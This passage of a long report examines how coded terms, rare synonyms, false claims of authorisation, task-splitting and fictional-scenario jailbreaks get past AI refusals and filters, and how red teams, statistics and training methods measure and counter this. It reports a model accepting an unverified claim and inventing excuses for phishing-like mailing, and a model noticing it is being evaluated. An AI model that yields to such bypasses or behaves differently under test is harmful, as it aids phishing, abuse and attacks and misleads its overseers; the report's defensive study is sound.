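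When the coded expressions were completely hidden, GPT-5 mini's error was 0.65, slightly lower than when it could see them. It apparently got little information from them, though some carry little meaning. The most frequent one in the dataset, for example, is a playful way of writing a common grammatical particle. DeepSeek did use the expressions, since its error rose from 0.80 to 1.16 when they were hidden.

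All five models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may decode such text better, which would help a provider's filter but also a user who wants the main model to understand a code word.

### Prompt logs from attackers' machines

In August 2026 Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat-research group, published an analysis of prompts that cybercriminals and security testers had written to AI tools. Programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave prompt logs on the computers that run them. Nick Biasini of Talos said in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* that the attackers had exposed these logs online through their own security mistakes.

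Talos found no sophisticated encoding. Most often, users told the model they had permission, and it complied. They said they owned the target, or that the work was part of a hacking competition or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. Others split a project across several sessions, or saved a general statement of authorisation in a file the model would read each time.

One exchange shows how little it could take to persuade a model. A user was sending "account" notices to addresses drawn from tens of millions of records, and the model called the practice "phishing-adjacent". It kept its main objection when the user argued about the law, but withdrew it when the user claimed that the addresses belonged to former members of the same website. The model accepted this claim without checking it and invented an innocent explanation for why the datasets were named after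 other companies.

Models were less willing to help with other requests. One refused to attack a live website without written authorisation and declined to help with a Portuguese form designed to steal login details. Another user spent a long time trying to persuade a model to look for flaws in a Telegram app, then switched to a model without such safeguards, which was easier than finding a wording that worked.

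Several users wrote in Turkish, Chinese, Spanish or Portuguese. Talos describes this as a clue to who they were and does not list it among the ways they got past refusals. None of these is a little-used language, so the logs don't show how people use the languages with the largest refusal gaps.

The one reported case of systematic rewording is Hephaestus, a toolkit that carried out break-ins without human supervision. Its operators wrote their instructions in neutral language and avoided openly offensive terms, though Talos relies partly on other reporting for this detail. Talos found little or no sign that the models objected. The wording may have contributed only slightly to this, because the operators also divided each campaign among more than a dozen specialised agents so that none had the full objective. Talos considers this division the core technique. The neutral verbs are also common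 words, so this is a kind of roundabout description rather than a use of rare expressions.

Google also reports that users posed as security researchers or students in a competition to get answers from its Gemini model. In one case, Gemini declined to identify weaknesses in a compromised system, then helped when the user claimed to be taking part in a competition. The user kept up this story for several weeks.

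### How much the logs can show

Talos does not report how many users or prompts it studied, so the absence of encoding does not set an upper limit on how often people use it. The evidence also varies between cases. For one operation that stole login details, Talos recovered instruction files but no conversation. For another, which mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers, it recovered conversations, but they did not directly connect AI to the mining software.

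People who leave their logs exposed may also be less careful with their wording, which would make encoding look rarer than it is. However, Talos describes some skilled operators as well as novices.

The subject matter of the logs is a bigger limitation. False claims of permission work in cybersecurity because many professionals make the same requests honestly, and Biasini told Axios that models have to support them. Someone who wants images of child abuse has no comparable excuse, so they have more reason to disguise the request. We can learn little about such users from the logs. If providers started to verify claims of permission, cybercriminals might have more reason to disguise their requests too.

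Finally, an analyst who doesn't know a code word may read the prompt as innocent. Some of the logs preserved the model's replies, which might reveal the subject, but the analyst would have to notice that the reply didn't match the apparent meaning of the prompt. An analyst could also overlook a rare synonym they understood, because it is neither sophisticated nor an encoding. Talos's finding is therefore good evidence that these users did not need ciphers, but much weaker evidence that none of them used rare expressions.

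### Altered wording in image and video generators

In January 2024, AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on the social network X. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traced them to the forum 4chan and a Telegram channel where people were using Microsoft Designer, a free image generator. Designer and DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind it, had safeguards against explicit images. Users got past them with altered names and with descriptions that contained no sexual terms.

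According to research by the company Graphika, reported in Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* (2024), 4chan users held daily competitions for weeks to find words that got past the filters of popular image generators. A crowd can test far more wordings than one person, and once somebody shares a successful one, everyone else can use it until the provider reacts.

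Microsoft reacted within days. It told VentureBeat (*Microsoft adds new restrictions to Designer AI*) that it had "strengthened" its "existing safety systems", without giving details. The changes included stronger filtering of prompt text, according to SiliconANGLE (2024), which cited 404 Media. 404 Media also reported that the earlier altered wordings no longer worked. Microsoft could therefore block these methods quickly once it knew about them, but these reports don't show how Designer would have handled new ones.

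OpenAI had a comparable problem with Sora 2, a video generator released in late September 2025. Users made videos of famous cartoon and game characters, and OpenAI soon added filters to block them. TheWrap's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Stresses Hollywood's Uneasy Alliance With AI* reported that chief executive Sam Altman warned that some videos would still get through and that the filters would take several attempts to get right.

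For *OpenAI Can't Fix Sora's Copyright Infringement Problem*, a 404 Media reporter then tested the filters. Sora 2 refused a request that named a Nintendo game but made an accurate imitation of the game when the reporter scrambled its title. It also refused a request that named a cartoon but reproduced the cartoon from a description of its characters. Scrambling a real person's name produced a figure who looked similar but was not an exact likeness.

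These are matched pairs like those in the benchmarks, and they show that a filter can block a name while the model still recognises altered forms of it. However, three examples chosen by a reporter can't give a success rate, and the harm in these cases was to copyright and people's control over their likeness. 404 Media suggested longer lists of banned phrases and more checks on finished images. The image checks don't depend on how the user phrased the request.

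Users need to disguise a request only if the provider has tried to block it. The German broadcaster DW reported that in January 2026 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, was producing sexualised images of real people in response to plain requests. xAI later limited image creation to paying subscribers and blocked such images of real people where they are illegal.

### Shared lists of coded terms

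The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, keeps a list of terms that offenders use to find and share such material. In April 2020, it announced that its analysts had spent months deciphering thousands of new terms (IWF, 2020). The analysts read chat logs and newsgroup posts and inferred the meanings from context. They were not allowed to ask offenders for information. Many of the terms look like normal search words, and some are suspicious only when combined with others on the list.

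The list grew from 453 terms in 2019 to 5,247 in December 2020, according to the IWF's *Keywords list*. Some of the added terms may have been new, but the IWF described a language that offenders had developed over time. So even a specialist body had apparently missed most of the vocabulary until it set up a project to look for it.

An AI provider that has never run such a project could be missing thousands of terms in this subject alone. It is unclear how many of them a model would interpret correctly, and the law limits how a provider can test this.

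The IWF tests new terms and adds them to the list every month. An IWF analyst writes in *Our Dynamic Lists* that a term may be slang for abuse in one language but mean something different when translated into English. A filter that translates prompts into English before checking them could therefore miss the slang meaning.

Only companies that join the IWF can get the list, which members use to moderate chat and filter search results. This restriction makes it harder for offenders to learn which terms to avoid, but it also prevents most outside researchers from checking what the list covers. Companies can also exchange terms directly. World Childhood Foundation's *TC Keyword Hub* (2021) describes a service from the child-protection organisation Thorn for sharing the search terms people use to look for abuse material.

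It is hard to tell how many companies use such lists. In a survey of technology companies for the Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025*, 22 of 57 respondents said they checked content against IWF data and 18 said they kept internal lists, but both figures combine keywords with hashes, which are digital fingerprints of known images.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere joined the IWF in 2025, according to the IWF's *How We Work With Companies*. Membership gives AI companies access to all of its services. In *Generative AI Model Providers*, the IWF advises them to use hashes to keep known images out of training data and uploads, and to block abusive web pages. It does not mention checking prompts for coded terms there, though its members may do so.

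A list can catch an expression only if people use it again in a similar form. Kaushik and colleagues recommend matching text approximately against regularly updated lists of slang, which would catch many respellings, and using slower language models only for harder cases. In CodedLang, 111 of the 184 distinct coded expressions occur only once. Each of the 900 coded reviews contains at least one expression, so these 111 account for at most about 12% of all occurrences, and a list of the other 73 would have caught at least about 88%. This is only a rough guide to how much a list might cover, because Wan and colleagues found most of the reviews by searching for expressions they already knew. One-off expressions are probably more common in reviews that nobody has selected this way.

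## Red-team exercises and what they can say about unknown expressions

Logs and term lists contain only expressions that somebody has already recognised. In a red-team exercise, testers try to get past a provider's safeguards, with the provider's permission, so that it can fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them. The testers can try wordings that appear in no log, but only those they know or can generate. If they find no bypass, the safeguards may be good, or the testers may not have known the right words.

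### Choices the organisers make in advance

Before testing starts, the organisers need to decide who the imagined attacker is, what they know, how many attempts they get, and what counts as success. An invented example shows how much these choices matter for rare expressions. Suppose a provider restricts ten subjects, each of which has one rare synonym. The model always refuses the plain wording but answers 20% of requests that use the synonym, and half of those answers are useful. Attempts are independent.

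| Synonyms the testers know | Attempts per synonym | What counts as success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any number | Any answer | 0% |
| 3 | 1 | An answer on one subject | 49% |
| 3 | 1 | A useful answer on one subject | 27% |
| 3 | 10 | An answer on one subject | 99.9% |
| 3 | 10 | Answers on all ten subjects | 0% |
| 10 | 10 | Answers on all ten subjects | 32% |

The model is the same in every row. The choice of testers matters most, because those who know none of the synonyms will find nothing, however long they work.

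Testers can know how safeguards work without knowing the rare expressions that might get past them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had unusually deep access when it looked for universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of the safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some defences so that the testers could probe others separately, and supplied "helpful-only" models with certain guardrails removed.

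None of this reveals which obscure words exist, but it makes a suspected word much easier to test. Testers can use a helpful-only model to check whether the model understands the word (u in the earlier formula) and the ordinary model to check whether it refuses (r). Because the helpful-only model doesn't refuse, they can also use it to check whether the filters miss the exchange (m). A tester with only a chat window sees just the combined result of all three.

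A limit on attempts affects some attackers more than others. A provider can suspend an account after several blocked requests, which hampers anyone still searching for a wording that works, but someone who already knows a working synonym may never trigger a block. A red-team exercise that allows unlimited attempts therefore overstates the danger from people who are guessing, while one that allows very few can understate the danger from a community that has already found wordings that work.

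Many exercises count only universal jailbreaks as success, which can hide rare expressions. In an exercise on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, none of the 183 participants got answers to more than five of ten questions, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks*. The result would also have been "no universal jailbreak" if they had got no answers. A synonym that unlocks only one subject out of ten does not change that result, although one subject may be all a user wants.

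CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from a Washington think tank, proposes grading each jailbreak on four scales instead:

- Universality is the range of requests it works for.
- Depth is whether it works for a single reply, a longer conversation, or a long task that the model carries out itself.
- Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting material is, compared with what people can already get.
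- Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce it.

A rare synonym would score low on universality but potentially very high on diffusion, because it fits in a short message and takes no skill to use. A little-used language would score higher on universality and lower on diffusion, at least among people who can't translate into it.

### No bypass in 300 phrasings

Suppose that testers draw 300 phrasings at random from some population of phrasings, and none gets past the safeguards. If a share p of the population would get past, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

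**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%**

If none of the phrasings in a test gets past the refusals, the upper bound on the true success rate is about 3 divided by the number of phrasings. If the true rate were higher than this bound, fewer than one test in twenty would find no successes. A bound of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 phrasings, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million.

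A 1% success rate would still be useful to an attacker who can keep trying. A hundred independent draws from the same population would include at least one success about 63% of the time.

The bound applies only to the population sampled. Suppose that one phrasing in a thousand contains a rare synonym, and that those phrasings, and no others, get past the safeguards. A random sample of 300 would contain no rare synonyms about 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰). The test would then find no successful phrasings, and its conclusion that at most 1% of phrasings work would be correct, but it wouldn't help a provider worried about people who deliberately choose the synonyms.

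Testers can instead draw all 300 phrasings from rare terms, which would put an upper bound of about 1% on the bypass rate for those terms. But they have to draw from a list, so the result can't cover terms missing from it.

The 300 phrasings must also be independent, and phrasings built from the same term usually are not. Thirty terms in ten sentences each make 300 prompts, but if success depends only on the term, the sample size is only thirty and the upper bound is about 9.5%. Repeating a prompt helps measure the randomness in a model's replies, but it doesn't add terms to the sample.

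Scoring errors raise the bound too. If the judge recognises only 80% of successful bypasses, a test that finds none limits the true rate to about 1.2%. The judge may miss more bypasses when they use rare expressions, since a judge who doesn't know a term can mistake a harmful answer for an innocent one. The planted-expression experiment gave very different refusal rates in three runs of the same training, so the bound applies to the model tested but not to its successor.

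### Terms that nobody has recorded yet

A record of real use can give a rough idea of how much vocabulary is missing from it. Suppose that moderators have recorded 1,000 uses of coded terms for a restricted subject, and that 40 of the terms appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is:

**share of future uses in unseen terms ≈ terms seen once / total uses = 40 / 1,000 = 4%**

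This works because each recorded use can stand in for a new one. If one use is removed from the record, its term will be missing from the other 999 only if it occurred once. Repeating this for every use gives 40 missing terms in 1,000, so about 4% of new uses from the same source should involve a term that isn't in the record. Sampling error adds at least 1.2 percentage points of uncertainty either way.

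The estimate measures the share of uses that involve unseen terms, so it can't be used alone to count those terms. There are about 400 if each accounts for 0.01% of uses, and about 4,000 if each accounts for 0.001%. The more common unseen terms contribute more to the total number of harmful requests, but any one unseen term could be enough for a determined user.

The calculation assumes that future uses come from the same population as the record. A community that changes its vocabulary when moderators learn it will produce more new terms than estimated, and so will a different community, even if it discusses the same subject.

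Recognition is a harder problem because moderators can't record a coded use they took to be innocent, and a term they always misread never enters the record. Suppose moderators recognise only 80% of coded uses, and the rest all involve terms missing from their record. Unrecorded terms then account for 20% of coded uses plus 4% of the remaining 80%, or about 23%.

One-off expressions make up at most about 12% of the uses in Wan and colleagues' coded reviews, so the estimated unseen share there is also at most about 12%. It could be considerably higher in unselected reviews.

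We can combine the two calculations if they concern the same population. If the 300 clean phrasings were a random sample of uses of the recorded terms, at most about 1% of uses of those terms would get past the safeguards. We don't know how the safeguards perform on unseen terms, so we cautiously assume that every use of them would get past. The total is then at most 0.96 × 1% + 4%, or about 5%. Four fifths of that comes from untested terms, so the provider would gain more from finding new terms than from running another thousand tests on the old ones.

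### Ways of widening the sample

Paraphrasing with a language model is the easiest way to get new wordings, but most of the paraphrases use common words. In Xue and colleagues' study, refusal training already carried over to such paraphrases, so including thousands of them can make a test look much broader than it is.

Red teams can make better use of a language model by asking the helpful-only version of the model under test to list unusual terms for a subject. An attacker gains little from terms that the model can't interpret, so its own vocabulary is the right place to search. This method would miss terms that the model can interpret but doesn't list when asked, as could happen in a model with modal aphasia.

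Automated attacks search a much larger space. OpenAI used over 700,000 A100e GPU hours to find universal jailbreaks automatically before it released GPT-5.6. If A100e means the equivalent of one Nvidia A100 chip, that is about 80 years on a single chip. But a search for universal jailbreaks may try a synonym that works for only one subject and will tend to discard it.

Native speakers can write natural-sounding requests and tell a refusal from a confused reply, as the annotators did for Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin in Anyanwu and colleagues' study. But they may not know specialist vocabulary, other regions' dialects or the slang of younger speakers. A subject expert such as a chemist may know obsolete trade names and laboratory abbreviations that no general speaker would think of, but not what recreational drug users call the same substance.

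Moderators and analysts who follow a particular community, such as the analysts at the IWF, are the most likely to know its code words. They know only the terms they have deciphered from places they can monitor. Learning these terms takes time, so they are most likely to miss new ones.

Even together, the groups miss some terms, but the overlap between their lists can show roughly how many. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. They catch, mark and release some, then check how many in a second catch have marks. Suppose experts list 60 terms, moderators list 50, and 15 appear on both lists. The experts listed 30% of the moderators' terms. If they also listed 30% of all terms, the total is 60 / 0.3 = 200. The two groups together found 95, so about 105 are missing.

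The estimate of 105 assumes that being on one list doesn't make a term more or less likely to be on the other. If both groups mainly list the best-known terms, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. If experts know only technical names and moderators know only slang, the estimate is too high. Organisers should therefore have the groups write their lists without seeing each other's.

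### What government tests and system cards report

Recent government tests have mostly looked for universal jailbreaks. In April 2026, AISI found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours of red-teaming, according to CNAS. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had provided, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but The Decoder reports that AISI could not verify how well the final safeguards worked.

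Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 reports a similar result, in which AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long tasks within days.

Despite OpenAI's large automated search, AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours, according to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card. The jailbreaks worked on long tasks, such as finding software flaws and building attacks, and did not seem to reduce the model's performance. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific jailbreaks, but AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

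These times are easy to overinterpret. If testers have the same chance of success in every hour of work, a single success after six hours is compatible with an average time of about 1.6 to 237 hours (95% confidence interval). So six hours for one model and two days for another would be weak evidence that the second is safer. The testers were also experts, so we can infer little from GPT-5.5's six hours about how long a novice would need.

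AISI's repeated success shows that skilled attackers, at least in cybersecurity, already have other ways past the safeguards and don't need to know a secret word. Rare expressions matter more for people without those skills, who can copy a word from a forum. A test that records only how long experts take to get past the safeguards does not measure this risk.

Later models seem to resist jailbreaks better, though not consistently. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, including on longer tasks. OpenAI ran new automated attacks on the model and trained it to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. But jailbreak resistance got worse during the development of GPT-6.2. OpenAI responded by adjusting the refusal boundaries for high-risk requests, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*,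 a review of the system card.

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. If that makes the model refuse more often, tests will overstate how often it refuses in ordinary use. A blunt request in a standard test set is probably easier to recognise as a test than a short question containing an obscure synonym, so results from blunt requests could be less realistic.

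AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, covers how well the models attack a simulated company network. AISI switched off the cybersecurity safeguards for this work, so the results show what an attacker could gain from a successful bypass but not how hard it is to find one.

These reports make it hard to tell how well the models handle uncommon wording. The robustness chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has headings for fixed sets of jailbreaks, jailbreaks over several messages, and prompt injection (hidden instructions in material the model reads), but none for languages or encodings. OpenAI says testers of GPT-5.6 used "a diverse set of approaches", without identifying them.

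A provider has good reason not to publish working prompts, but it could publish a good deal without them. For rare expressions, the most useful figures would be:

- the number of distinct terms and languages tested, and who supplied them
- the share of terms that the model understood, refused and answered
- the share of answers that the filters missed
- the number of terms that were absent from refusal training and the filters' training data.

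The last figure is the most important, because a 99% refusal rate on terms the provider trained against is weak evidence of how often the model will refuse terms the provider has never seen.

### Disclosing a bypass

Reporting a bypass privately gives the provider a chance to fix it before others can use it. OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, takes measures against them and tests again. If the report concerns a rare synonym, the provider should also test related words, because a community that has one synonym for a subject often has several.

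Publishing the word pressures the provider and lets other companies protect their models, but it also gives everyone else the bypass. A complicated jailbreak may take some skill to reproduce from a general description, while anyone who reads a published synonym can use it immediately. Other providers may be slower to react, and people who run open models on their own computers can avoid updates altogether.

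Publishing a term can also affect later models, because a model trained on web pages that explain the term in plain words will probably understand it better. That might help refusals carry over from the ordinary word, but it might also let a term get past refusals when it was previously too rare for models to understand. A sensible compromise is to share the exact term privately with affected providers and publish the kind of wording, the number of terms tested and the results. The IWF's members-only list already works somewhat like this.

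Providers and governments have no agreed way to handle reports of jailbreaks. After Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, researchers at Amazon and several other companies reportedly got past its safeguards. Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem or withdraw the model. The US Commerce Department then barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic cut off all public access. Anthropic called the finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it had received only verbal evidence.

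The dispute was partly about whether this was a jailbreak. Willison (2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, who at Anthropic's request had read the White House's report on the incident. Moussouris thought the prompts worked because they were "defensive requests", and that Anthropic could not remove the model's ability to answer them without making it worse at fixing software. At least this part of the dispute would have been easier to resolve if organisers had agreed in advance what counted as success.

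CNAS proposes that two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, run a standing process for receiving jailbreak reports. They would reproduce each jailbreak, test variants on other companies' models, grade its severity and authorise publication. Testing across companies would be especially valuable for rare expressions, because different models may have learned the same term from the same web pages.

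iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an article on a Greek technology news site, relays a December 2026 complaint from the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum about what happens after a provider closes a report. A security researcher, working with colleagues from the CERT team at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, had described seven jailbreaks. Two worked on Claude, and the researcher reported both to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved".

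A few days before Anthropic's stock-market launch in November, the researcher retested one of the two, called Inception, and found that the same prompts still worked. The researcher says that Anthropic did not answer reports about this, and that even a basic blocklist would have stopped it. The original reports are marked "resolved", which is Anthropic's recorded position.

CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, a public warning from April 2025, describes a jailbreak called Inception that asks a model to imagine a fictional scenario. It lists Claude among the affected services. If the researcher used the same method, Anthropic had about 19 months to deal with it.

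The retest can't show whether Anthropic never fixed the problem or fixed it in one model and lost the fix in a later one. Either would be a failure of regression testing, which is easy to do when the provider has the exact prompts. "Resolved" could also mean only that staff had finished with the report. A more useful label would list which models the provider retested, when, and whether it tried reworded versions.

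The blocklist argument is stronger for a rare synonym than for Inception, because the synonym has to appear in the prompt in some form for the bypass to work. Blocking exact prompts would have stopped this retest, but anyone could have told the fictional story in different words.

### Legal limits on testing

Testing is most difficult where the output itself is illegal. To confirm that a code word gets past an image generator's safeguards against child sexual abuse material, a tester might have to create an illegal image, and good intentions do not automatically protect the tester. This leaves a gap in testing on a subject where specialists have recorded thousands of coded terms.

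In November 2025, the UK government proposed an exemption in an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. It would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the IWF, to test whether models can produce this material. The exemption would protect testers only once it is in force and ministers have authorised them. It would not give independent researchers or the public a general right to run such tests.

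Providers can partly test a term without producing images. With a model like Janus-Pro, a provider could record whether a response begins with a refusal or with the marker that starts an image, and stop the model there. It could also check whether a filter flags the term, or whether the term changes the model's activations as plain wording does. These methods measure refusals and detection, but not whether the finished image would have been harmful. Providers still need legal advice, because stopping early does not necessarily make the attempt lawful.

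National security rules can also restrict testers. The Commerce Department's order on Fable 5 covered all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Taken literally, it would have included most of the staff of AISI, which had found a jailbreak in the same model, and many of the native speakers a provider would need to test little-used languages.

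## Trials of changes to training and training data

When testers find a wording that gets past a model's refusals, the provider can change what the model learns. The simplest change is to add the wording to refusal training, and the most thorough is to remove the restricted material from the data before pretraining.

### More varied refusal examples

A provider can have a language model reword, translate or encode the harmful requests it already uses in refusal training. This affects r, the chance that the model refuses a request it understands. Paraphrases in common words add little, because refusal training already carried over to them in Xue and colleagues' experiments. The useful additions are wordings the model doesn't yet treat as equivalent to the plain one. A provider can list languages and standard encodings and generate examples in each, if its translations are good enough. It can't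 generate examples for a rare synonym or code word that its staff haven't thought of and its software hasn't produced.

In the earlier example of overlapping lists, experts and moderators together found 95 of about 200 terms. Suppose each of the 200 starts with the 17% chance of harm calculated for the invented "uncommon" term, and that training raises the refusal rate for the 95 known terms from 40% to 98%. The chance of harm for those 95 falls to about 0.6%, and the average over all 200 falls to about 9%. Each of the other 105 terms keeps its 17% chance unless the new refusals carry over to it. In the feet study, adding deliberate misspellings to the refusal examples did not reliably make refusals carry over to the planted expression.

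Adding more training examples of the same kind has mixed effects. In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) gave conventional refusal training to the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base models. They used either 800 or 5,000 harmful requests, mixed with harmless ones, and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe reply. With the larger set, the success rate of rewording requests in the past tense fell from 66% to 50% on the 8B model and from 69% to 40% on the 70B model. But the success rate of Self Cipher, a jailbreak based on a pretend secret code, rose from 50% to 58% on the 8B model and stayed near 95% on the 70B model. The larger set also had a lower proportion of harmful requests (14%, compared with 24%), which may have offset some of the benefit of its size.

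Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained three open models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini to prevent jailbreaks in other languages, but the training made the models less safe (*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*). BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* describes a small experiment on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on safety examples that included written reasoning as well as refusals. Safety carried over to other languages better when the experimenter translated the reasoning too.

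The main drawback of broader refusal training is that the model also refuses harmless requests, especially those containing ordinary words that double as code words. A provider that adds such a word to its refusal examples also needs harmless examples that use the word in its everyday sense.

### Reasoning about a request before answering

Wang and colleagues suspected that models with refusal training already have the knowledge to refuse many unfamiliar wordings but don't use it. To test this, they drew many replies to each request and, in effect, scored only the safest. On the smaller model, the success rate of past-tense requests fell from 50% with a single reply to 20% with the safest of 64.

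This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can appear safe in this test even if its refusals don't depend on the request. If a model refused 5% of the time at random, 64 replies would include at least one refusal about 96% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁴).

Their proposed remedy, Safety Reasoning with Guidelines, trains a model to write out its reasoning before it replies.

1. GPT-4o receives each harmful request together with guidelines. These tell it to reason in steps, reflect on its reasoning, score the safety of that reasoning from 0 to 1, and base its final reply on the score.
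2. One model discards responses that don't follow the guidelines, and another discards those that don't refuse.
3. The researchers delete the guidelines from the prompts and train the new model to produce the reasoning and the refusal from the request alone.

The table compares attack success rates after conventional refusal training and after training with reasoning, using the larger set of requests.

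| Kind of request | 8B, refusals only | 8B, with reasoning | 70B, refusals only | 70B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Past tense | 50% | 17% | 40% | 19% |
| Self Cipher | 58% | 0% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Jailbreaks collected online | 45.5% | 4% | 70% | 4% |
| Persuasion | 92% | 44% | 72% | 38% |

The past-tense requests come closest to uncommon wording because only their phrasing changes. Despite its name, Self Cipher leaves the request in ordinary language, so its 0% result doesn't show that the models can handle real encodings. None of the tests used rare synonyms.

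In a smaller trial, the instruction to act on the safety score lowered the success rate of jailbreaks collected online. They succeeded 30% of the time against a model trained only to reason, 11% when the model also reflected and scored itself, and 4.5% when it also had to base its reply on the score. Without that last instruction, one model gave its reasoning a safety score of 0 but still answered the harmful request, another case of a model detecting harm without refusing.

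Wang and colleagues also used PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request. It succeeded 58% of the time against the 70-billion-parameter model trained to reason. They found that many of the successful attacks used invented roles or scenarios, and adding a guideline about these to the prompt cut the success rate to 4%. Like a longer list of refusal examples, this fix depended on seeing the attack first.

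Training with reasoning raised the models' average scores for coding, maths and using software tools by two to three percentage points. These tests don't measure whether the models refuse harmless questions more often. Reasoning also adds time and computation to every reply.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a similar method for its reasoning models. OpenAI includes the relevant safety policy in the prompt when generating training examples, then removes it from the examples so that the model learns to recall the policy and reason about it. In a further stage, another model, given the policy, scores the answers. OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o at both refusing jailbreaks and answering harmless requests. It also claims that the method generalizes well to unfamiliar situations, but the announcement gives no success rates for unfamiliar wordings.

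It does give one example of an encoded request. In its written reasoning, o1 decoded the message, recognised that the user wanted help avoiding the police, and refused. Such reasoning can raise both r and u, the chance that the model understands a request. Suppose a model without reasoning understands 40% of encoded requests and refuses 60% of those, so it answers 16% overall. If reasoning lets it understand all of them, it must refuse more than 84% to be safer than before.

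Written reasoning may not help at all if a model can draw something but can't work out in words what its name means. Aerni and colleagues suggest letting such a model produce images as part of its reasoning, so that it could examine what an unfamiliar phrase refers to before it replies.

In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI tested jailbreaks designed for models that don't deliberate, and expects new ones that target the reasoning itself. This concern applies less to a rare synonym, which can work without confusing the model's reasoning if the model knows what the word means but never considers whether the policy covers it.

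Later work found that some unsafe behaviour survives this training. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained smaller models on safety reasoning written by reasoning models. They then sampled eight replies to each harmful request. For many requests that had first received an unsafe reply, more than half of the sampled replies were safe. The unsafe replies tended to produce activations closer to those of the model before its safety training.

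Pathmanathan and Huang used this difference to choose the reply whose activations least resembled the original model's. Averaged over many pairs of models, this cut attack success rates on three benchmarks by 28%, 31% and 35% of their previous levels. They call the loss of ability minimal, but accuracy fell by 7.6% on a maths benchmark and 11.4% on a general knowledge benchmark. The method also requires generating eight replies instead of one. Ability fell much more when the teacher was weak. A 14-billion-parameter model lost about half of its general ability after learning from the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter one.

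### Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

OpenAI's next method scores the content of the model's answer rather than whether it was right to refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain the change using two requests to OpenAI's o3, which had learned to refuse through deliberative alignment. Both requests asked for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. The model answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the blunter one.

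Safe-completion training gives each answer a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both from 0 to 1, and multiplies them:

**reward = h × s**

Helpfulness includes safe alternatives and clear explanations of why the model can't do what the user asked. The scores in this table are invented.

| Answer to a restricted request | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
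| Partial instructions | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Safe overview with alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The model therefore learns to give as much help as it safely can. Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, and tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe-completion training made answers safer on dual-use prompts, which could have a harmless or a harmful purpose, and about equally safe on openly malicious ones. Safety declined slightly on malicious prompts about illegal activity, though the researchers think the extra failures were probably less severe.

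Raters who didn't know which of the two versions had produced each answer judged 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-training answers. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-training answer more helpful in 30%.

OpenAI also compared o3 with GPT-5, which had safe-completion training. GPT-5's safety score was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. These models differ in many other ways, so the controlled pair better shows the training method's effect. GPT-5's failures were also milder. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

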